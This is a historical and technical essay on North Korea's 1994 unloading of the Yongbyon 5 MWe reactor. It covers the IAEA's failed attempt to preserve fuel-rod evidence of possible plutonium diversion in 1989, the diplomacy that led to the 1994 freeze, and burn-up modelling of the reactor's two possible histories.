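# North Korea's 1994 Reactor Discharge and the Loss of Evidence About Its Past Plutonium Production

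## The Yongbyon reactor and the question of its first core

In May and June 1994 North Korea removed all the fuel from a small reactor at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, had asked to select fuel rods from known positions in the reactor and keep them for measurement, but North Korea refused. The rods mattered because the two sides disagreed about whether they were the reactor's first load. North Korea maintained that they were, and that all but a few damaged rods had been in place since the reactor started up in 1986. The IAEA could not rule out that the operators had removed much or all of the first load in 1989, put in fresh fuel, and extracted enough plutonium from the old fuel for one or perhaps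 two bombs.

The first-core question is whether the fuel discharged in 1994 was the reactor's first core or its second. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes an answer as "vital" to the Agency at the time (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's formal name). Eight years after the discharge, the Agency still had no answer.

### From natural uranium to plutonium

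The 5 MWe reactor is named for its electrical output of five megawatts, but its heat output matters more for plutonium production. Most estimates put the heat output between 20 and 30 megawatts, and a status update from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2005) gives 25 megawatts as full power.

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases heat and a few fast neutrons. Graphite around the fuel slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so the reaction keeps going even in unenriched fuel. Carbon dioxide gas carries off the heat. Uranium-238 nuclei absorb some of the neutrons and, after two radioactive decays over a few days, become plutonium-239, the isotope weapon designers want. If the fuel stays in the reactor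 too long, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which is undesirable in a weapon.

Britain and France developed reactors of this type in the 1950s to make both bomb plutonium and electricity. North Korea followed the British version, Magnox, named after the magnesium alloy around its fuel. The physicists Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in their reconstruction of the North Korean case, *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, point out that the design suited the country's industry because it needs neither enriched uranium nor heavy water. The alloy corrodes in water, so used fuel cannot stay in a storage pond for long, and the operator has to seal it in canisters or process it chemically. North Korea could therefore give a civilian reason for owning a processing plant, so the plant's existence alone did little to show whether its purpose was military.

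Heat and plutonium rise together, because the same fissions supply both the heat and the neutrons. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, gives the working rule for one year's output of weapons-grade plutonium in kilograms:

$$m_{\mathrm{Pu}} = P \times C \times 365 \times 0.9 \times 10^{-3}$$

*P* is the heat output in megawatts, and *C* is the year's actual heat as a fraction of what non-stop full power would give. The last factor amounts to 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. At 25 megawatts and a *C* of 0.8, probably the most this reactor could achieve, the rule gives about 6.6 kilograms a year.

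Burn-up is the heat a tonne of fuel has released, measured in megawatt-days per tonne (MWd/t). A 50-tonne core running at 25 megawatts gains half a megawatt-day per tonne every day. In simulations by Christensen and colleagues, a tonne of Magnox fuel contains about 0.2 kilograms of plutonium at 200 MWd/t and 0.56 kilograms at 600, while the share of heavier, less useful plutonium isotopes rises from about 2 per cent to 5.5. Burn-up is therefore a good guide to the amount and quality of plutonium in a rod, but a poor guide to when it was irradiated, because a few years at high power can produce the same burn-up as many years at low power.

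This plutonium cannot be used while it remains in the fuel, a highly radioactive metal of which it makes up less than a tenth of one per cent. To extract it, the operators first have to shut down the reactor, because North Korea seems not to have mastered refuelling at power, which the Magnox design allows in principle. They then remove the rods, preferably let them cool for a few months, dissolve them and separate the plutonium chemically. This chemical stage, called reprocessing, produces radioactive waste. At Yongbyon it took place in a building 180 metres long and six storeys high, which North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2014), the operators usually unload the core after a few to several years and reprocess all of the fuel. A secret stock of plutonium from this reactor would therefore imply a shutdown long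 enough to empty many fuel channels, and waste stored somewhere. The plant's capacity was probably not an obstacle. Albright estimated that the first processing line could at best handle a full core in three and a half to five months, though he said it might have been much slower in practice.

The fuel rods were stacked end to end, up to ten in each of the vertical channels through the graphite. A rod was about 50 centimetres long and 3 centimetres thick, and weighed some 6.2 kilograms. Albright gives 812 channels, as do Christensen and colleagues, while the defence reference site GlobalSecurity, in *Yongbyon (Nyongbyon)*, gives 801. The full complement was about 8,000 rods, but Albright puts the number in the reactor before the 1994 discharge at about 7,700, because the operators had removed damaged ones earlier. Either way, the load came to roughly 50 tonnes. Fuel at the centre of the core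 accumulated several times as much burn-up as fuel near the edge, which is why the inspectors cared so much about where each rod had been.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in December 1985. The treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a separate agreement with the IAEA accepting safeguards, which are IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. North Korea's agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the treaty and about as long after the reactor started up. The agreement required North Korea to submit an initial report listing all the nuclear material in the country, which the IAEA then had to check.

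A state's declaration is incorrect if the listed material is missing or is not in the stated amount and form, which inspectors can test by counting and sampling it. If the state has left something off, the declaration is incomplete, and inspectors have no listed item to examine. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) uses different verbs for these tasks, saying that inspections began in May 1992 to "verify" the report's correctness and to "assess" its completeness. Christensen and colleagues go further, arguing that ordinary safeguards could confirm only correctness until a later instrument, the Additional Protocol, gave inspectors wider access. They concede that special inspections, which the older agreements already provided for, could in principle have been used to check completeness too.

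Inspectors use seals, cameras and regular visits to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where verified material has been. In *Letter dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak (1994), transmitted a count of the equipment at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. It included more than 40 metal seals, six surveillance cameras and a counter for spent fuel rods, among other devices. The monitoring was extensive by 1994, but the IAEA had not watched the 5 MWe reactor between 1986 and 1992, and a seal fitted in 1992 could not show what had happened in 1989. For those years the Agency had only North Korea's account and whatever physical traces remained.

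### The declaration of 1992 and the shutdown of 1989

In its initial report, submitted on 4 May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium at the Radiochemical Laboratory just once, in 1990, from damaged rods out of the 5 MWe reactor. The amount was about 90 to 100 grams, far too little for a bomb. Accounts differ on the number of rods. GlobalSecurity gives 86 rods reported as removed in 1989, while Christensen and colleagues write of a few hundred.

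The IAEA's findings began to diverge from this account in July 1992. Inspectors had sampled the plutonium and waste that North Korea presented as the products of that one campaign. The plutonium and waste did not match each other or the fuel's declared history, and Albright reports that dating of residues pointed to separation work in 1989, 1990 and 1991. On this evidence, the undeclared plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms. Inspectors estimated that undeclared fuel from an older, Soviet-supplied research reactor at Yongbyon could explain a few tens of grams at most, so kilograms would have had to come from the 5 MWe reactor.

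In December 1993 the US defence secretary, Les Aspin, said on television that North Korea had shut the reactor down for 100 days in 1989. That shutdown would have given North Korea the opportunity it needed. In June 1994 another American official told Albright that Aspin's number was rough and that the shutdown had lasted nearer 70 days.

Albright based his estimate of the refuelling time on Calder Hall, the British station whose reactors resembled North Korea's, where one machine could discharge about 120 rods a day. At that rate, one machine at Yongbyon would have needed about 65 days to empty the core. Loading fresh fuel with the same machine would have taken 50 to 100 percent as long, for a total of 100 to 130 days. A 70-day shutdown would therefore have been long enough to replace half to two-thirds of the core. Two machines could have replaced all of it, but Albright did not know whether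 North Korea had one or two in 1989, and this was his most important uncertainty. He estimated that North Korea could have removed 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel, containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. Christensen and colleagues, who assume a lower burn-up, put a full core at 8.8 kilograms. The shutdown made it possible to remove some or all of the core, but it is not evidence that North Korea did so.

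### Two histories for one reactor

North Korea declared that the reactor ran on one core from January 1986 to April 1994, and that operators removed some damaged rods during the 1989 shutdown. Alternatively, the operators may have replaced the whole core during that shutdown and then run the reactor harder than they later admitted, so that by the time inspectors arrived in 1992, the new fuel had reached the burn-up the old fuel would have had. They could also have replaced only part of the core, such as half.

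The dispute was hard to settle because the two histories converge. Christensen and colleagues modelled both and found that the reactor's power and average burn-up would have been virtually the same in either case from the first inspection onward, so even perfect power measurements in 1992 would not have shown what happened in 1989.

Nor does the total burn-up of the 1994 fuel decide it. Albright thought the average lay somewhere between 400 and 800 MWd/t. He worked out how hard the reactor must have run to get there, as a share of continuous operation at 25 megawatts:

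| Average burn-up in 1994 | If the fuel dated from 1986 | If the fuel dated from 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 MWd/t | 25% | 45% |
| 800 MWd/t | 55% | 85% |

He doubted the 85 per cent figure, which is more than the reactor could plausibly sustain, and he thought both figures in the upper row were too low for its actual performance. Figures in the middle of the range fit either history easily. American officials also believed that the reactor had run badly in its first years and much better after 1989, which makes the second column easier to believe. Complete operating records might have narrowed the range, but North Korea handed over few records. The remaining evidence was the variation in burn-up from rod to rod inside the core.

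### The special inspection and the "unique status" claim

Before the fuel became the main issue, the IAEA tried to investigate past reprocessing through the waste it left. In the autumn of 1992, member states gave the IAEA information about two sites at Yongbyon that looked like hidden stores for reprocessing waste. Officials had visited one of them in September and seen a one-storey building under military control, but the new information suggested that it also had a level below ground. Waste from an undeclared campaign would have been strong evidence of how much fuel North Korea had processed. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on intelligence from a third party. The IAEA answered that its doubts came from its own samples and North Korea's own statements, and that given those doubts it could not ignore the information about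 the sites.

On 9 February 1993 the Agency's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection. Article 73 of the safeguards agreement allows such an inspection when the information a state has provided is "not adequate" for the Agency to do its job. The International Peace Institute (2010) describes the provision as unused until then. Inspectors need the state's agreement for the extra access, but if the state refuses, the IAEA's Board of Governors can declare the matter "essential and urgent" and call on it to comply. The Board did so on 25 February.

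North Korea responded on 12 March 1993 by giving notice that it would leave the NPT, which allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. North Korea blamed the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and a demand to open military sites that it said were unrelated to nuclear work. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

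The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. One day earlier, after talks in New York, North Korea and the United States issued a *Joint Statement* (1993). In it North Korea said it had decided "to suspend as long as it considers necessary the effectuation of its withdrawal". The statement did not specify what this meant for inspections, and the two sides spent the next year arguing about it.

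In Blix's view, nothing had changed. Article 26 keeps the safeguards agreement in force while North Korea is a party to the treaty, and a state remains a party until its withdrawal takes effect. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993) records that North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, disagreed in September. He said that his country was in a "unique and extraordinary situation" and that how far the agreement applied was a matter for consultation. Blix, who had told Choi two days earlier that the Agency's list of inspection activities was not "a menu to select from", replied that the safeguards agreement was the only legal basis for relations between the two sides.

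By April 1994 North Korea had developed its position into a legal doctrine of "unique status". In the memorandum that Pak sent to the Security Council, the Foreign Ministry argued that the safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993. It said that North Korea's parliament had approved the agreement only on the premise that the United States would not threaten the country with nuclear weapons. It also accused the IAEA of breaking the agreement first by inventing the inconsistencies. Under the law of treaties, such a breach would entitle the other party to suspend the agreement.

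The IAEA has a much stronger case on the text. The agreement lasts as long as treaty membership, and North Korea did not withdraw, so the agreement did not lapse. The charge of fabrication is not backed by a rival analysis of the samples. The memorandum is stronger on practice. The IAEA's own *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) reports that inspectors went to Yongbyon in May and August 1993 and did only a fraction of their normal work, mostly servicing cameras and checking seals at two facilities. The Agency protested but went anyway, because it would otherwise have lost continuity of knowledge altogether. The memorandum also quotes Blix as saying that a further arrangement, in February 1994, had covered the content of an inspection and "not the legal grounds" for it. North Korea read each of these compromises as acceptance of its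 status.

In practice, the doctrine meant that North Korea would let the IAEA confirm that nothing had gone missing since February 1993, when full inspections stopped, but would not allow work that bore on earlier years. When inspectors asked in March 1994 to take wipe samples from surfaces in the plutonium-handling area of the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea refused because, as the memorandum openly states, such samples concerned the correctness and completeness of the initial report.

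Inspecting the reactor's fuel fell on both sides of that division. The IAEA had expected to watch a refuelling in the last week of April 1993, but North Korea postponed it, and in September the Agency repeated that it must be present whenever the refuelling took place. Tracking the rods as they came out was ordinary continuity of safeguards, even on North Korea's reading, but recording which channel each rod came from and setting some aside to measure would have reopened the question of what happened to the fuel in 1989.

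## The discharge of April to June 1994 and the response to it

According to the IAEA's September 1994 report to its General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, the Agency gave North Korea its requirements for the refuelling in February 1993. This was more than a year before the refuelling took place, and the same month in which the Agency asked for the special inspection. The central requirement was that inspectors choose certain fuel rods from known positions as the operators took them out of the core, keep them apart from the rest, and seal them for later measurement. *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Leventhal and Dolley, 1994) puts the number wanted at about 300 of the 8,000 rods.

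Inspectors had to select fuel rods for measurement as they left the reactor, even if the measurements themselves were made later. A used rod in a storage pond retains traces of its burn-up for years, but once it lies among thousands of others, an inspector who did not identify it during the discharge has to rely on the operator's word for where in the reactor it had been.

North Korea had itself told the IAEA's Board in February 1993 that checking the fuel rods at the next refuelling could clear up the inconsistencies. Pak Yong Nam, who headed its atomic energy department (he is not the UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon), recalled this in a letter to Blix in June 1994, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communications Dated 2 and 6 June 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). According to Pak, the IAEA's staff had replied that checking the rods could not do this, and had pressed for access to the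 two suspected waste sites. Now they called the rods indispensable. His charge that the Agency had contradicted itself is weak, because it had asked for both the rods and the sites in the same month and for different purposes. But the letter does show that North Korea understood early on what the rods were worth as evidence.

### The notice and the refusal

In December 1993, Blix told the Board that safeguards in North Korea no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" that its declared installations and material were in peaceful use. After North Korea blocked some of the agreed work at the Radiochemical Laboratory in March 1994, the Board and the Security Council called on it to let the inspectors finish. The dispute was still unresolved on 19 April, when North Korea notified the Agency that it meant to refuel the 5 MWe reactor "at an early date".

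North Korea planned to start the discharge on 4 May. Pak Yong Nam gave its version of the next few weeks in a telex, which the IAEA circulated to its members as *Communications Dated 21 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). He wrote that North Korea had asked the Agency to come and remove its seals so that work could start on time. According to Pak, the Agency had promised to send two inspectors on 26 April and three more later, but did not send them because it refused to attend a discharge at which it could not select rods.

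If he was right, the absence of inspectors at the start was partly the Agency's choice. That choice would have been understandable, since attending on North Korea's terms meant watching the operation without the one measure the Agency had called indispensable. But the unloading went ahead without the inspectors, so the Agency did not observe the first days directly.

North Korea made its refusal public on 3 May, in answers that a Foreign Ministry spokesman gave to the state news agency. Pak (1994), in *Letter Dated 5 May 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, passed them to the Security Council. The spokesman said that inspectors could watch the rods come out and keep all the discharged fuel under seals and cameras, but could not select rods and measure them. "The selective measurement of the fuel rod can never be allowed", he said, because it would amount to a routine or ad hoc inspection,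 the ordinary kinds under the safeguards agreement, and so ignore North Korea's "unique status". He added that the Agency would only use such measurements to invent another inconsistency.

In the same answers, the spokesman qualified this "never" by saying that the IAEA could measure the fuel once North Korea and the United States had settled the nuclear issue in a package deal. He also warned that if the IAEA persisted, North Korea would replace the rods according to its own plan, whether or not inspectors were there.

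### From 12 May to 2 June

On 12 May North Korea told the IAEA that it had already begun discharging the reactor. It had removed the relevant seals itself, for what Pak Yong Nam called technical and safety reasons. Inspectors were on their way at the time, according to Leventhal and Dolley.

In his telex of that day, Pak Yong Nam said North Korea would permit the selection of channels and the securing of rods, "even during the core refuelling operation", if another round of talks with the United States took place. Those talks would have to allow the removal of the unique status as part of a package solution, and the Agency would have to show itself impartial. He pointed out that unloading had only just started, so the opportunity still existed.

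The United States, by contrast, would not hold another high-level round of talks unless North Korea first ensured that inspectors could later measure how much plutonium it had diverted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* reports that Secretary of State Warren Christopher, speaking in New York on 27 May, held out the prospect of "a more normal relationship" and urged North Korea not to do anything that would prevent the talks. The IAEA refused to let the scope of its inspections depend on progress in political negotiations. North Korea would not preserve the evidence before the talks, and it continued to remove fuel from the reactor.

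The Agency told North Korea that discharging fuel without the required measures was a serious violation of the safeguards agreement, and Blix reported this to the Security Council on 19 May. He asked North Korea to pause the discharge until the measures were in place. In a telex of 21 May, Pak Yong Nam refused, citing the state of the reactor and technical safety, and compared the Agency to a thief raising a hue and cry. He agreed, however, to receive two Agency officials for discussions.

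The talks ran from 25 to 27 May in Pyongyang and failed. North Korea proposed a method that it said would let the IAEA work out the rods' original positions later, but the Agency's team did not accept this as a substitute for selecting rods during the discharge. On 27 May Blix wrote to the UN Secretary-General that "almost half of the fuel" was already out, and that the pattern of removal had prevented the full range of safeguards measures. He wrote that, at the present rate, the Agency would lose the chance to select rods to its standards "within days". A European diplomat quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought about five days remained.

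The speed of the discharge was a surprise because North Korea had told the Agency that it planned to take two months, and several American and IAEA officials had expected it to need much longer. Albright collected the explanations given at the time. American officials told the *Washington Post* that North Korea was using a new, faster unloading machine that Western intelligence had not known about. An IAEA official said the machine had reached the reactor only a few weeks before unloading began, and another said the operators had started working 24 hours a day.

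The rough figures support them. Cochran and Paine (1994), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, cite an IAEA official as saying that about 5,000 rods had been removed by 1 June, and a Japanese news report that the job was virtually finished a week later. Removing about 7,700 rods between 12 May and 8 June averages about 285 a day. Even if work had started on 4 May, as originally planned, the average would be 220. Albright's yardstick for 1989 was the rate of one machine at Calder Hall, about 120 rods a day.

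The pace of the 1994 discharge does not establish that North Korea could easily have emptied the whole core during the 1989 shutdown, because the fast machine may have been new in the spring of 1994. The discharge does show that outsiders knew little about North Korea's refuelling equipment, which makes any estimate of what was possible in 1989 less certain in both directions.

The speed of the discharge also affected the diplomacy. At 250 rods a day, the operators were emptying about 25 of some 800 channels daily, and each exchange of telexes between Vienna and Pyongyang took a day or more. The Security Council met on the evening of Monday 30 May. The UN Security Council's *3383rd Meeting* (1994) records that the president opened the meeting at 9.15 and closed it at 9.20, after reading out a text that the members had agreed beforehand. In the UN Security Council's *Statement by the President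 of the Security Council* (1994), the Council "strongly urges" North Korea to continue the discharge only in a way that "preserves the technical possibility of fuel measurements, in accordance with the IAEA's requirements". It also called for immediate consultations and asked Blix to keep inspectors at the reactor.

The Council did not order North Korea to stop. It issued a statement rather than a resolution, as it had in March. Leventhal and Dolley attributed the March choice to fear that China would veto anything stronger. The statement's wording about the IAEA's requirements still mattered, because North Korea was by then claiming that its own method preserved the technical possibility of measurement, and the wording made the Agency the judge of that claim.

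On 31 May the IAEA sent North Korea three options for the rest of the discharge. The Agency later reported that any one of them would have preserved its remaining ability to assess the core's history. It had also concluded, in answer to North Korea's argument against a pause, that no technical or safety reason ruled out any of the options.

North Korea rejected all three options on 2 June. In its telex, which is in the same IAEA circular as Pak Yong Nam's letter, it called them a repetition of the demand to select and secure rods. It said such work was a check on the completeness of its initial report, which it could "never permit" while its unique status lasted. It also complained, with some justification, that the Agency's team had promised to study North Korea's method and report back, but that Blix had gone to the Security Council with a conclusion before the team returned to Vienna.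 Blix did write on the final day of the talks, but he could hardly have waited for a long technical review given how quickly rods were leaving the core.

That same day, less than three days after the Security Council's statement, Blix reported that the remaining opportunity was gone. He wrote that the Agency's ability to find out whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in the past was "seriously eroded" and that the situation was irreversible. Because North Korea had also refused to open the suspected waste sites, the Agency could not provide assurance that the country had not diverted nuclear material, which is the purpose of comprehensive safeguards.

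### What the inspectors and cameras could see

IAEA inspectors missed the first days of the unloading, but they had reached the reactor by 18 May, confirmed that unloading was under way, and were present for most of what followed. Some contemporary accounts wrongly give the impression that nobody was watching. One *Washington Post* report of 21 June described North Korea as withdrawing the fuel "without inspectors present".

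The Agency's instruments were already running when the visiting team arrived. On 27 May North Korea gave the team a list of them, which the Agency published in *Communications Dated 27 and 28 May 1994 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1994). Two cameras in the reactor hall monitored the core and the movements of the refuelling machine. A counter with several kinds of radiation detector and position sensors detected the rods as they passed through the transfer channel to the storage pond. The hatches had seals and radiation detectors, and two more cameras covered the pond building. At an earlier inspection North Korea had let the Agency replace the counter's computers, and had allowed an uninterrupted power supply for the surveillance equipment and better lighting around the pond.

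These measures were good mainly for detecting whether anyone was taking fuel away. Each rod that left the core had to pass a counter and go into a pond monitored by cameras. Coverage was imperfect because North Korea had broken seals at the beginning and no inspector was present for about a week. But the IAEA reported in September that its inspectors could be "reasonably confident" that none of the discharged fuel had been diverted, which largely supported North Korea's denials.

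The inspectors could not choose a rod, confirm for themselves which channel it had come from and at what height, and put it under a separate seal. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in a written answer that North Korea had not allowed the Agency to "verify independently where different rods had been located in the reactor" (Hansard, 1994).

North Korea disputed even this. Pak Yong Nam insisted on 6 June that the operators were recording channels, baskets and rod positions and that inspectors confirmed the records every day. He quoted, in order to attack it, the Agency's answer that future measurements "would have no practical value" because they would rest on operators' records it could not verify and nobody could now reconstruct the arrangement of the rods in the core. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, went further in an interview for Frontline's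 *Robert Gallucci* (2003), saying that the North Koreans had "shuffled the fuel elements when they came out". His recollection, nine years later, is stronger than anything in the Agency's reports of the time, which describe a pattern of discharge that ruled out the required measures. The loss does not depend on deliberate shuffling, because even an orderly discharge would have left the Agency relying on North Korea's account of the order.

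In July, after the core was empty, North Korea further restricted the inspectors, limiting them to replacing seals and maintaining cameras at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. They could not examine the fresh fuel stored at the reactor, so they could not tell whether the operators had removed some of it, possibly to begin reloading. They also could not audit the reactor's operating records, which North Korea said should be the basis for any future reconstruction of the core. In September North Korea agreed to let them check the fresh fuel again.

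### Sanctions, Carter and the freeze

The United States broke off its talks with North Korea on 3 June and said it would seek economic sanctions in the Security Council. Gallucci told a congressional committee on 9 June that "this act undercuts the basis for our dialogue". On 8 June, with the core almost empty, North Korea had hinted that it might accept full inspections if negotiations resumed. The State Department turned this down, saying that North Korea had "crossed the point of no return".

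The IAEA's Board acted first, though its means were limited. On 10 June it found that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and suspended all the Agency's technical assistance except medical aid, which Albright values at about $250,000 a year. North Korea responded on 13 June by announcing its immediate withdrawal from the Agency. Its Foreign Ministry said that it would no longer allow even the inspections it had accepted under its unique status, and that the inspectors would have "nothing to do any further in our country". The withdrawal changed little legally, since the safeguards agreement was tied to the NPT, but it put the remaining surveillance of the discharged fuel at risk. This risk was now much more urgent than the question of the core's history. Albright estimates that the fuel contained 25 kilograms of plutonium, give or take 8, which was enough for four or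 five bombs.

Washington's push for sanctions soon met opposition from China and Japan, so American diplomats moved to a plan for sanctions that would tighten in stages, and began circulating a draft resolution in mid-June. The draft would have taken weeks to pass, and the first mild measures would have taken effect only after a further 30-day grace period. These details come from newspaper reports that Senator D'Amato (1994), in *President Clinton's Korea Policy*, read into the Congressional Record as evidence of the administration's disarray. According to the same reports, a slow start was tolerable because American and South Korean officials thought the rods would be too radioactive to handle for another month or two, and that extracting the plutonium would then take some months more.

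North Korea had said that it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and it might respond before they took effect. Gallucci recalled a "little history lesson" from his opposite number, Vice Foreign Minister Kang. Kang told him that the United Nations had been a belligerent in the Korean War, which had ended only in an armistice, so UN sanctions would break the armistice. American officials therefore prepared for a military response to the sanctions. At a meeting of the National Security Council in the Cabinet Room, the defence secretary, William Perry, presented three options for reinforcing American forces in the region. In Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, Perry says that "we were willing to risk war" and that the government had also seriously considered attacking first, with a strike on the reactor and the reprocessing plant.

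Jimmy Carter, the former president, interrupted that meeting with a telephone call from Pyongyang. He had gone there as a private citizen, with the White House's consent, after a three-hour briefing from Gallucci convinced him that sanctions could lead to war. Carter reported that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, would freeze the nuclear programme and let the inspectors stay while the two countries negotiated. He told Gallucci that he was about to announce the terms on CNN. He then told Kim, in front of a television crew, that the United States had stopped its sanctions effort. This was untrue, and Carter later apologised for saying it.

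The officials in the Cabinet Room decided to accept the idea but, in Gallucci's phrase, to "raise the bar just a bit higher". Carter's terms ruled out reprocessing the discharged fuel but did not clearly rule out loading fresh fuel and restarting the reactor, which Carter later admitted he had neglected to mention. Washington made a ban on refuelling and restarting the reactor an additional condition. In his first public response, on 16 June, the president treated the offer as a report still to be tested (Clinton 1994, *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters on North Korea*). One White House official told the *Washington Post* that his colleagues saw perhaps a 50 per cent chance of a real opening, a 35 per cent chance that North Korea was merely stalling, and a 15 per cent chance that it could make concessions to an outsider that it could not make to the American government.

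North Korea confirmed the terms on 22 June. That evening, Clinton told reporters that he would suspend the pursuit of sanctions in return for "a verifiable freeze", under which North Korea would not refuel the reactor or reprocess fuel while the talks continued (Clinton, 1994, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). The IAEA's inspectors and equipment would verify the freeze, so the deal depended on the surveillance that North Korea had threatened on 13 June to end.

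Under the freeze, North Korea promised to maintain the continuity of safeguards, as it had promised many times before, but it was not obliged to let the Agency investigate past diversion or otherwise help establish what had happened in 1989. Talks opened in Geneva on 8 July, the day Kim Il Sung died, and resumed in August. They led in October to the Agreed Framework, which postponed the question of past plutonium production.

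### The dispute over past and future plutonium

American officials had been arguing among themselves about that question well before the refuelling. Michael Gordon reported in the *New York Times* on 18 June, in one of the articles D'Amato reprinted, that Pentagon officials had considered limiting North Korea's future programme more important than solving the mystery of the earlier diversion. The administration overruled them and made the ability to trace past plutonium a condition for high-level talks. The terms announced after Carter's visit omitted this condition. Gordon noted that the government had dropped it "by exclusion", without saying so, while the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, maintained that policy had not changed.

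The IAEA insisted on accounting for North Korea's past plutonium production because its job includes checking that declarations are complete. Blix told the Security Council that without the rods he could not verify "the amount of plutonium produced" in North Korea. If the country had kilograms of undeclared plutonium, inspectors monitoring the declared fuel would not find it, and a freeze on new production would not address it.

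Another concern was what a country could do without being penalised. North Korea had refused a special inspection, claimed a legal status that no other state had claimed or recognised, and then made the second main test of its declaration impossible. Zalmay Khalilzad, a Pentagon planner in the previous administration, complained that Washington was "doing the very thing that we said was unacceptable" and said this would damage its credibility elsewhere.

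Gallucci also thought the past was important. He later wrote a history of the crisis, *Going Critical* (2005), with Joel Wit and Daniel Poneman, two other officials who had worked on it. In his *Frontline* interview he says that preserving the reactor's history was "very important" because the dispute had begun over whether the North Koreans were lying, and the discharge had destroyed one of only two ways to find out. The US government had warned North Korea not to discharge the reactor and felt it had no choice but to stop meeting.

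Yet he defended the eventual settlement almost entirely by its effect on future plutonium production. At a meeting of former officials recorded in the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Confrontation with North Korea* (2003), he said that without a deal North Korea's plutonium programme would by then have produced at least 100 nuclear weapons, with capacity for 30 more each year. He conceded that the agreement had brought no new inspection regime or extra transparency, because the negotiators had not thought they could get them. He proposed judging the deal by whether the United States was better off with it than without it, even if North Korea could not be trusted.

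The figure of 100 is a projection, and most of it depends on two larger reactors that North Korea was still building in 1994. It assumes that North Korea would have finished them and run them well, but the argument does not depend on the exact number. Albright calculated that the new reactors would raise North Korea's capacity to make weapons-grade plutonium more than tenfold, and Blix's Agency was hearing that the first might start up in 1995. The disputed quantity of plutonium from 1989, by contrast, was enough for perhaps two bombs and would not grow.

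The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* makes a harsher version of the Pentagon's argument, that demanding an accounting was itself dangerous. It criticises the United States' "crime-and-punishment" strategy of trying to penalise North Korea for old violations. It argues that threats and isolation gave North Korea more reason to want a bomb, and that "by focusing on the past, this strategy lost sight of the future". Meanwhile, the reactor had kept producing plutonium until its fuel held enough for five or six bombs.

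It is harder to say whether a different American policy would have saved the evidence. North Korea's telex of 12 May offered rod selection in exchange for another round of talks, and Washington could have tested the offer while most of the fuel was still in place. That would have been a much smaller concession than the one it made six weeks later, when it agreed to talks after the evidence had gone. But North Korea had attached conditions vague enough to let it refuse whenever it liked, including one that the IAEA be impartial, which North Korea would judge for itself. Granting talks on those terms might only have slowed the discharge, though even that would have been useful in the last week of May.

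By mid-June, North Korea could no longer meet a condition that it preserve the rods' positions. Insisting on it would have meant no talks at all, while 25 kilograms of plutonium sat in fuel cooling in a pond and the inspectors were under notice to leave. This is the best argument for what the administration did. It applies only partly to the waste sites, which the freeze also left out, because a special inspection there could still have yielded evidence. North Korea's UN ambassador said on 17 June that inspectors would never see those sites.

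"Humpty Dumpty has fallen down", Blix told the *Independent* in July (Whitaker 1994, *N Korea's plutonium 'must be inspected'*). He thought the Agency might still learn something from the fuel, but never as much as it could have learned by its own method. He saw only one way to remove the uncertainty, which was for North Korea to make a new declaration of its plutonium and then let inspectors examine the metal, which it denied having.

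## What measurements of the fuel rods could have shown

After the discharge, inspectors could still have measured how much plutonium the fuel contained, because that depends only on the rods, but they could no longer check when the operators had loaded it into the reactor. The IAEA told its General Conference in September 1994 that later measurements of selected rods were meant to verify that nobody had diverted fuel in the past and that the discharged load "was indeed the first core". Inspectors were to measure the radiation from about 300 rods, calculate how much heat each had released, and plot the results on a plan of the core.

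### Why the average burn-up was not enough

Christensen and colleagues calculated both histories with a standard reactor-simulation program, on the assumption that they had to end at the same average burn-up.

| | One core, 1986–1994 | Whole core replaced in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel removed in 1989 | Damaged rods only | Full core at 178 MWd/t |
| Plutonium separated from it | About 0.09 kg, as declared | Up to 8.8 kg |
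| Average burn-up of the 1994 fuel | 648 MWd/t | 648 MWd/t |
| Plutonium in the 1994 fuel | 27.7 kg | 27.7 kg |

An inspector who perfectly measured every rod in the storage pond would have found a total of 27.7 kilograms of plutonium under either of the two histories. The histories differ by 8.8 kilograms, which was in fuel that had left the reactor five years earlier.

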